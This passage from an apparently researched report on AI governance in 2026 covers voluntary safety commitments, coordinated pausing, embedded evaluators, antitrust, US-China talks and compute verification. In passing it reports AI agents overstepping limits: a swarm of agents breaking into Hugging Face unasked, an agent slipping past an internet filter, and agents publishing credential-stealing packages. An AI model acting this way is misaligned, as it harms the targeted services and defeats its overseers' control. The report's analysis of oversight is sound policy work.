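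Mengesha thinks transparency may be enough to improve coordination a good deal, and that a country or a few laboratories could start without waiting for a global agreement. This seems right for crises in which everybody wants the same outcome and only needs to know what the others will do. It is less convincing when a company would lose money by acting on its plan, for example by withdrawing a popular model. For those cases he suggests that companies post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act. Somebody with authority would then have to decide whether a company had failed and, if so, keep the money.

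He also sees ways the registry could go wrong. Companies might file impressive plans that they can't carry out, and everyone might feel safer than they are. The companies might also persuade the panel to leave out the crises most awkward for them.

### Did the promises change anything?

This record can be read as evidence that voluntary promises spread good practice. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. But governments were also pressing companies for safety plans at the time, first in Washington and then in Seoul, so Anthropic's example was not the only cause. Karnofsky's account of the work on ASL-3 is better evidence that a promise can change what a company does, because he describes how the change happened. However, his account comes from inside the company that made the promise.

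Companies may instead have promised what they would have done anyway, like states that sign shallow treaties. The scores fit this explanation fairly well. Every company kept its promise to describe what its models can do, which helps sell them, but few could show that they had kept the promises that mainly help other people. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories scored higher because the commitments already suited how they worked. In the AI Safety Index, the four companies that signed the White House commitments rank above the five that didn't, but more careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

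A better test would measure how companies changed after signing and compare that with changes at similar companies that never signed, as researchers did for chemical plants under Responsible Care. But nobody scored the AI companies before July 2023, and almost every large American developer signed, so there are few similar companies to compare them with.

Each reading is probably true of some promises. Companies have adopted new practices when these were not too burdensome and someone had shown that they worked. There is no good evidence that a promise alone has made a frontier developer give up its position in the race.

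Promises that are easy to keep may still matter more than they seem to, because governments can turn them into law. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to publish the kind of frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily. Karnofsky has found that policymakers are much more willing to require what companies already do than what no company does yet. Consistent with this, he doesn't think any government has come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause.

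## The attempt of 2026 to slow AI development together

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone. Later that year, people at several frontier developers looked for a way to slow down without leaving the careful companies behind. By early December, two companies had slowed some of their work and six had signed a voluntary accord, but no rival companies had agreed with each other to slow down.

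### From the July statement to the White House

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They also warned that competition kept each company and country from slowing down alone. One copy lists 1,171 signatories, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, while Gan counted more than 1,300.

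The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge helps much more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma.

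On 12 September Amodei published his plan for pacing and gave two reasons for it. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking skills. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack, which nobody had asked for. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

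His first step was for every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if its rivals did not. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. The third was coordination with authoritarian governments. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

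OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also voiced support.

Later that month OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to concentrate on safety. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run had got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards, so the company itself would decide when to end the pause.

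Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. It covers how each company monitors its own models and doesn't limit how fast the models improve. The Standard reports that the companies accepted deadlines at the meeting on 3 December. By 31 December each is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models don't get into computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls and will "aim" to have an independent committee of the board review compliance.

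### Two proposals on one day

On 30 November Anthropic and OpenAI each published a plan for limits that would apply to everyone. Amodei proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Public agencies or licensed testers could block a model's training or release. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor.

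Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares their plan with Amodei's. OpenAI's limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The companies would agree on the limits among themselves, whereas Amodei wants legislators to set them.

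OpenAI also proposed a way to measure when a model reaches a limit. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. If it gave the pieces that actually came next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower number means better prediction. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published in November. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to solve open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next piece of text a probability of about 37%, and a model at 0.70 would give it about 50%.

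Pachocki suggested that developers commit not to pass a common limit until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A numerical limit would make a breach easier to define than a phrase like "dangerous capability" would. But he acknowledged that developers use different test data, and that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its perplexity. A company could therefore respect the limit and still build a much stronger system. OpenAI also calculates its figures with private code, so outsiders can't check them.

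Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure, but there are no reports that he or any other developer has accepted a limit based on it. OpenAI's essay doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Without those details, the proposal gives developers no new reason to slow down.

### What the companies did, and what outsiders can check

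Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He says the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and was not responding to an incident (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that advance its models to projects that include alignment.

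Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead, a six-week delay could erase nearly half its lead. But starting six weeks late may delay the release by less than that, since the company can prepare in the meantime and perhaps train faster afterwards.

Anthropic also adopted a rule that for 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone. Based on the models of AI races, we would expect a company acting alone to choose a shorter wait.

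Anthropic kept releasing models in these months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic held back the general release of some newer models until it had better safeguards against misuse. The releases are consistent with Amodei's plan, since he defined pacing as something short of halting progress. So far, though, Anthropic has delayed future products more than the ones it already sells.

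The blog's main complaint is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. But the blog also provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic told investors, in the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month". A company that misleads investors in a prospectus risks legal penalties, so the statement is more credible than an essay. Here a central authority, securities law, made a voluntary measure easier to believe.

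| Measure | State of affairs on 3 December | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI says it stopped work at a real competitive cost | Little beyond OpenAI's own account |
| Anthropic's delay | Pretraining due to start in January | The statement in the prospectus, but not the dates |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Announced as an experiment | Almost nothing, unless evaluators report on it |
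| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | METR's staff at work since October | What METR publishes |
| White House Accord | Signed, with most deadlines still ahead | Whether companies name auditors and their boards meet |
| Common limits on perplexity | A proposal from OpenAI | OpenAI's published figures, but not the data behind them |

### How much the evaluators can see

Embedded evaluators could fill many of the gaps in the last column. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, roughly as its own risk assessment teams do. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings. METR can object to the redactions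 in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic gives evaluators three tiers of access, and only METR has the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological threats, is in this tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

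These terms came out of difficult negotiations. Anthropic and OpenAI at first sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that reports would leak trade secrets. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs at thezvi, concludes that the access falls short of what the companies promised, since even a well-intentioned company has intellectual property to protect.

Six people may also be too few. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, but he would still rather have them there than not.

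The evaluators' independence matters as much as their number. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators who own no shares in the company and don't depend on it for money. But Anthropic chooses them, and other developers have no say. METR can at least appeal to the public, so it is closer to Ostrom's accountable monitors than an ordinary paid auditor is.

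### A design for pausing together

*Coordinated pausing*, a 2023 paper by Alaga and Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a five-step scheme for developers to pause together. Unlike a general moratorium, the pause begins only when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

| Step | What exists in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Developers or outsiders test frontier models for dangerous capabilities | Widespread, though companies choose many of the tests |
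| 2. If a model fails, its developer pauses | Partly: OpenAI paused after incidents, and Anthropic delayed training without one |
| 3. Others are told, and pause work on similar models | Some sharing of information, but no duty to pause |
| 4. The developer studies the danger and adds safeguards | Yes, mostly inside each company |
| 5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold | Each company decides for itself |

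Under the scheme, a developer would stop training and deploying the model, restrict access to similar models already in use and hold back related research. The scheme can't work for open-weight models because their developers can't recall them.

The third step, which would make the pause collective, is the one most clearly missing. When OpenAI stopped work in September, no rule or contract required its rivals to do anything. According to Diario TI, OpenAI complained that without shared standards, a company that slows down can't know whether the others are doing the same.

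Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, companies publish their test results and rely on public pressure, which is close to current practice. In the second, they sign a contract with penalties, or an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum makes pausing a condition of membership. In the third, a single auditor tests everyone's models, tells all the developers when a model fails and decides when they may resume. In the fourth, all this is a legal requirement under a regulator.

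They preferred the third version as a compromise between what would be useful and what companies might accept, and thought the law should eventually require pausing. They worried that a contract alone would not be enough, because a company can break it and pay the penalty. If an early release is worth $3 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, the company gains $2 billion by breaking the contract.

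At the time they thought only ARC Evals, the group that became METR, could serve as the common auditor. METR now works inside Anthropic, but on terms that make that role difficult. Its team there can't share what it learns even with METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects, and Anthropic withholds its model designs partly because evaluators may also work for rivals. These precautions make companies willing to let auditors in, but they also stop an auditor from privately warning one developer about another's model, though METR could still publish a warning to everyone.

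Companies can also abuse a common trigger. Alaga and Schuett noted that a leading company might declare a danger to delay its rivals, and that one that had fallen behind might want a pause to catch up. Developers might also improve their methods during a pause and then advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that stopped only large training runs could therefore improve safety less than its length suggests.

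### Why the law may treat a slowdown as a cartel

Suppose two developers each release a model every six months because each fears losing customers to the other. If they agree to release one every nine months instead, their customers get four models from each company over three years rather than six. A court would call it a cartel if two cement makers agreed to cut production by a third, and customers of AI companies might complain of the same harm.

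In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids those that restrict competition. A good motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers lost at the Supreme Court after arguing that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The law doesn't stop a company from slowing down by itself, so Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's pause don't raise this problem, but an agreement between them to match each other would.

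In September the Buist lawsuit brought the antitrust question to court. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to a story headlined "AI safety or market control?", about accusations that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI were slowing AI progress. The prospect of a lawsuit can discourage companies from discussing safety cooperation, even though a lawsuit doesn't show that such cooperation is illegal.

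Alaga and Schuett suggested that companies could reduce the legal risk by making their commitments independently, communicating through an auditor, not sharing commercial secrets and not retaliating against developers that don't take part. This advice conflicts with much of the theory of self-enforcing agreements, which relies on conditional promises and retaliation. Unconditional commitments are therefore the safest in law but also the easiest for rivals to exploit.

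Experts disagree about whether Congress should grant an exemption. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, while Altman says OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) goes further and calls the request for an exemption "a ruse".

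In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of a panel of antitrust experts opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a particular plan. Several doubted that Congress would write a good exemption, and one pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that harmed competition. The Chamber is a business lobby and does not name the experts it quotes, but a panel chosen to help AI companies would probably have been more favorable to an exemption.

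Guidance would probably be enough to protect common tests, warnings about dangers and perhaps a shared auditor. It is much less certain that guidance could protect an explicit agreement about speed, which comes closest to restricting output. A law requiring every developer to slow down would avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making an agreement with each other.

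### Motives, markets and China

**Regulatory capture.** David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to control. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Axios expected new accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). The worry is reasonable, since a rich company can afford auditors and delays more easily than a new competitor.

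Some details of Amodei's proposal count against the charge. He wants states to be free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted protection would probably ask for the opposite on both points. His waiting period would also affect companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, more than those far behind. In any case, legislators can judge a rule by whom it burdens without deciding whether its supporters are sincere.

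A reputation for safety might attract investors and customers. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, eleven days before the second essay, and rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. However, an important stock index was adding Anthropic that day, which forced some funds to buy, so even Tech Trenches doesn't attribute the rise to the essay. Anthropic had also warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow it down and cost it revenue. OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

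**Self-judgment.** Anthropic decides when its security and alignment are good enough to start training, and where capability research ends and safety research begins. That boundary matters for the 14-day rule because the two kinds of research overlap. Amodei agrees with the general criticism, writing in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution". He proposes relying on evaluators now and law later. Mowshowitz supports both but doubts that a legal duty to publish risk assessments would have much force, because an unwilling company could satisfy it with an empty document.

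**China.** Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the lead is about seven months, as Finke put it, a single delay of six weeks would shorten it by a fifth at most. A permanent rule could shorten it more. Suppose the rule made American developers wait 60 to 90 days twice a year, and each day of waiting delayed their progress by a day. A seven-month lead would then disappear in about 14 to 21 months if Chinese companies kept up their pace.

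This calculation exaggerates the loss, because companies could do other work while they waited. Amodei thinks that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage, and he wants export controls to preserve the American lead in the meantime. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett also thought the danger was overblown, partly because they expected any pause to be short and Chinese companies to have little incentive to build frontier models. Their expectation about Chinese companies hasn't held up, so the case for a longer slowdown now depends more on slowing China too.

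### What one unfinished episode can show

Amodei thinks his "Race to the Top" spreads good practice "in a decentralized manner" and more strongly than people realise, but he also thinks only law can bind everyone. The autumn of 2026 offers some support for both claims. OpenAI voluntarily matched Anthropic's promise of access for evaluators within days, and Amodei says the White House Accord recommended similar steps for the industry. But the promise of access spread much faster than agreement on what evaluators could see and publish. The Hugging Face attack had also made OpenAI's safety a public issue by the time Altman replied, so Amodei's example may not have been the main reason for his quick response.

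OpenAI slowed some of its work after its agents had caused trouble, and Anthropic says it slowed some of its own without any such prompting. Both companies' rivals remained free to continue, so the episode refutes the most pessimistic view, that no leading developer will slow any of its work under those conditions. It doesn't show whether developers can coordinate, because neither company held back in exchange for a rival's restraint. The delays were also short enough that each company could expect to remain among the leaders.

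The next few months will provide better evidence. By the end of January, outsiders should be able to see whether the six companies have hired auditors and whether their boards have met. METR may be able to say whether Anthropic met its own higher standard before it started pretraining. A harder test will come if a rival takes the lead while Anthropic still thinks its safeguards are inadequate, because another delay would then hurt Anthropic much more than the first one did.

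## Cooperation between governments on AI, and how compliance could be checked

Companies can't bind their rivals abroad, so Amodei's plan for pacing depends in the end on governments. Governments have been meeting about AI safety since November 2023, when Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that the most advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm.

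### Summits, institutes and scientific panels

Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. In Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. But a summit can't make any government accept its conclusions, and in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a closing statement that China and dozens of other countries signed.

The Bletchley meeting also led to the International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It summarises the evidence on what AI can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, and deliberately recommends no policies. A common set of facts could help governments cooperate, since players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments stopped cooperating when they didn't know where the danger began. But Bengio's group can't require companies to share test results.

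The national institutes do more practical work together. Their network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In their first joint exercise, institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and found that small differences in method changed the results. Later exercises covered more languages, and then agents that carry out tasks by themselves. Any agreement would need this work, because two governments can't enforce a limit if they get different scores from the same model.

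The network dropped the word "safety" from its name in December 2025. China isn't a member, and the institutes mostly need companies' consent to test unreleased models. Chatham House thinks the institutes could still become trusted public authorities in a crisis and suggests the network host rapid-response teams, perhaps starting with countries that already share intelligence. Funding may limit this. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

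The United Nations has set up a scientific panel of 40 experts, due to report every year, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. Both include China and the many countries that have no institute in the network. Chatham House warns that the UN works by consensus, which tends to weaken a text until the least willing government accepts it, and that the UN generally can't override a state's wishes on technology.

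### Binding law in Europe and the American states

The European Union is a central authority for companies that sell AI in its market. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

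California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report "critical safety incidents" to the state. A similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company that earns billions.

Other governments might copy such laws, or companies might find it easier to follow the strictest one everywhere. Chatham House finds that this "Brussels effect", in which European rules spread worldwide, has yet to appear in AI. Many governments that might have copied the EU have turned away from hard regulation or towards deals with the United States or China. However, most major AI companies have agreed to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice.

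### What the duty to report incidents caught and missed

The EU's requirement that companies report serious incidents is a useful test because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face just before the Commission gained its powers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines whether OpenAI had to report the attack.

The makers of the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The law counts an incident as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Legislators wrote this definition for finished AI products and didn't adapt it when they added rules for the underlying models. On a literal reading, OpenAI didn't have to report the attack, because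 nobody was hurt, Hugging Face isn't critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects.

The Commission has tried to fill this gap. Its guidelines and the code of practice, which OpenAI signed, both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds courts or companies.

The law also mainly covers models on the European market, and the main attacker was an internal model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. LawAI thinks the law applied to the attack more naturally through GPT-5.6 Sol, which also took part and was released by OpenAI on 9 July. The duty might not apply to an attack by internal models alone, even though a company's internal models may be its most capable.

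OpenAI, an American company, reported the attack on another company to the AI Office, a European regulator, and the law lets the Commission share such information with American officials. But OpenAI also disclosed the attack publicly, so the case is weak evidence that the duty to report makes companies reveal what they would rather hide. OpenAI did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

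California's law would have covered even less. Three of its four categories of incident apply only if physical harm has already occurred, so a foreign state could steal a model's weights without anyone having to report it. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a material increase in catastrophic risk, which the developer must judge. Reports can be "short and plain", and the state can't pass them to other developers whose models might fail in the same way.

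LawAI recommends that California require reports of events anyone can recognise, such as a model getting round its developer's controls, whether or not harm follows. It suggests that Europe protect companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation regulators do, so that they have less reason to stay silent.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have so far agreed to little more than talks about AI. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold these talks, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a narrower aim, a protocol to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026).

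In September, at a summit in Washington, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets out both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Neither statement defines an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether a stolen model or a market crash would count, and who would answer on each side.

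A crisis channel between the United States and China could still be valuable. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Both governments want to avoid a war over a mistake, so they need a credible way to explain themselves more than they need penalties. The channel only helps if both sides keep it open and use it. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that Beijing suspended a hotline in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but then used it little. Their defence officials began new talks on crisis communication in November 2026.

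Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Nine days later Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent says they agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. This goes further than a November 2024 statement in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side could easily check the new promise, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approved its target.

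By December it was unclear whether the incident channel was working. The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, Vice-Premier He Lifeng, apparently did not hold a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. Trump and Xi have another chance to discuss it at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

The United States and China are still competing. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China objected, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Access to chips is one of the few rewards Washington could offer China for keeping a safety agreement, but it can't offer that reward if it intends to withhold the chips whatever China does.

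### What Chinese officials and advisers say

Chinese leaders describe AI risk in terms similar to those Western governments use. In September Xi said at the White House that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that he repeated the point in Shenzhen and called for more coordination on safety risks.

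Chinese officials are much less receptive to calls for a slowdown that come with export controls. When Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, asked for both in September, the foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security wants faster work on a system for managing AI security risks.

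At a forum in Hong Kong, government advisers rejected the November essays by Amodei and Altman. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. However, The Free Press Journal reports that he would accept restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. This is close to Amodei's proposed limit on AI that improves itself. Gong Ke, who directs a state-backed research institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also called for mandatory incident reporting, and for the two countries to agree on which incidents they must report.

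These advisers don't speak for the government, and officials may be more or less flexible in private. But the remarks suggest that negotiators might make more progress on a ban on particular dangerous systems than on a general slowdown, which would keep China in second place.

### Britain's proposed compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a global AI agreement, the Manchester Compact. Britain will lead the G20 in 2027, and he wants the group, which includes the United States, China and the EU, to adopt the compact at its summit that November. He had first promised in September to seek a global deal, when he presented Britain as an honest broker (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

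Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four principles:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

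The compact specifies no consequences for a country or company that ignores its four principles, and the G20 has no means of enforcing them. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails. A government could agree to all four principles without changing anything, so how much the compact changes in practice will depend on the detailed standards that Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish before the Miami summit.

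Timing is another weakness. The institute told Burnham that AI capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain. Burnham accepts that the world can't wait until November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The incident reporting could start much sooner, since willing countries lose little by agreeing on common definitions before the others join.

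### How much computing a cheat would have to hide

Independent checks are the hardest of Burnham's principles to apply between rivals. Chatham House says China cannot accept rules that give third parties access to confidential model weights and training processes. American companies also keep theirs confidential. Most proposals for verification therefore start with computer chips, which inspectors can count without reading anything stored on them.

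Suppose states agree to ban training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which California's law begins to apply. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip that went on sale in 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run at that limit would take about 2.9 million chip-days. The table shows how long a secret site would need, assuming each chip and its cooling use 1.4 kilowatts.

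| Chips at the secret site | Power | Time for the run now | Time if methods become eight times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 29 days | 4 days |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 9.5 months | 36 days |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 8 years | 1 year |

Katzke and Futerman's claim that data centres are too large to hide is true of the site in the first row, which draws 140 megawatts and needs power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. But a large factory could conceal the site in the second row, and an ordinary warehouse could conceal the one in the third.

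The last column matters because developers keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the amount needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the same result would take an eighth as much computing after two years. A fixed limit on computing would then allow far more capable models, and a limit strict enough to prevent them would have to cover much smaller sites. Newer chips would shorten all these times further.

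### Checking without trusting one inspector

**Counting chips** is easiest at the factory. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so inspectors could compare its output with the chips that each country declares. They would struggle to trace chips sold before the count began. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would fill the site in the table's second row. China also makes its own chips, though Bessent thinks they are probably many years behind. Inspectors could count those only if China let them into its factories.

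**Locating chips** relies on the speed of light. A signal travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 2 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. A cheat can delay the answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. He could, however, copy the secret key that identifies the chip and answer from a different machine in Singapore, or keep the chip off the network. Chatham House lists chips that report their own use among the tools that don't yet exist at scale and may need public money. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, which is why the United States now restricts rentals as well as sales.

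**Monitoring data centres** needs the least cooperation, because each state can use its own satellites and study records of power use and equipment purchases without having to trust a common inspector. But these methods show only that a large data centre exists, not what it is used for. The same site could be used to train a forbidden model one week and answer customers' questions the next. A cheat could also split a training run between many smaller sites. This slows training, but researchers have already trained modest models on computers in several countries at once.

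**Records of training runs** could show inspectors what the chips were doing without revealing the model. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save snapshots of the model they are training. The developer would keep the snapshots secret but give inspectors a short code calculated from each one, which would no longer match if anybody altered the snapshot. Inspectors would later choose part of the run, and a sealed computer that both sides had examined would repeat it and report only whether the results matched the snapshots.

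Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a site secretly uses 10% of its chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 30 at random have a 96% chance of picking at least one used for that run. If the site uses only 1%, they need to examine about 300 for a 95% chance. But sampling works only on chips the inspectors know about. Repeating a calculation on AI chips also gives slightly different results, and engineers would have to show that a cheat couldn't hide anything within those differences.

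**Inspectors on site** could do much of this without new technology, by counting machines, sealing cables, and interviewing staff. Each side could send its own team, so neither would depend on a neutral body's judgment. The host would worry about spies, and the inspectors would again see only declared sites.

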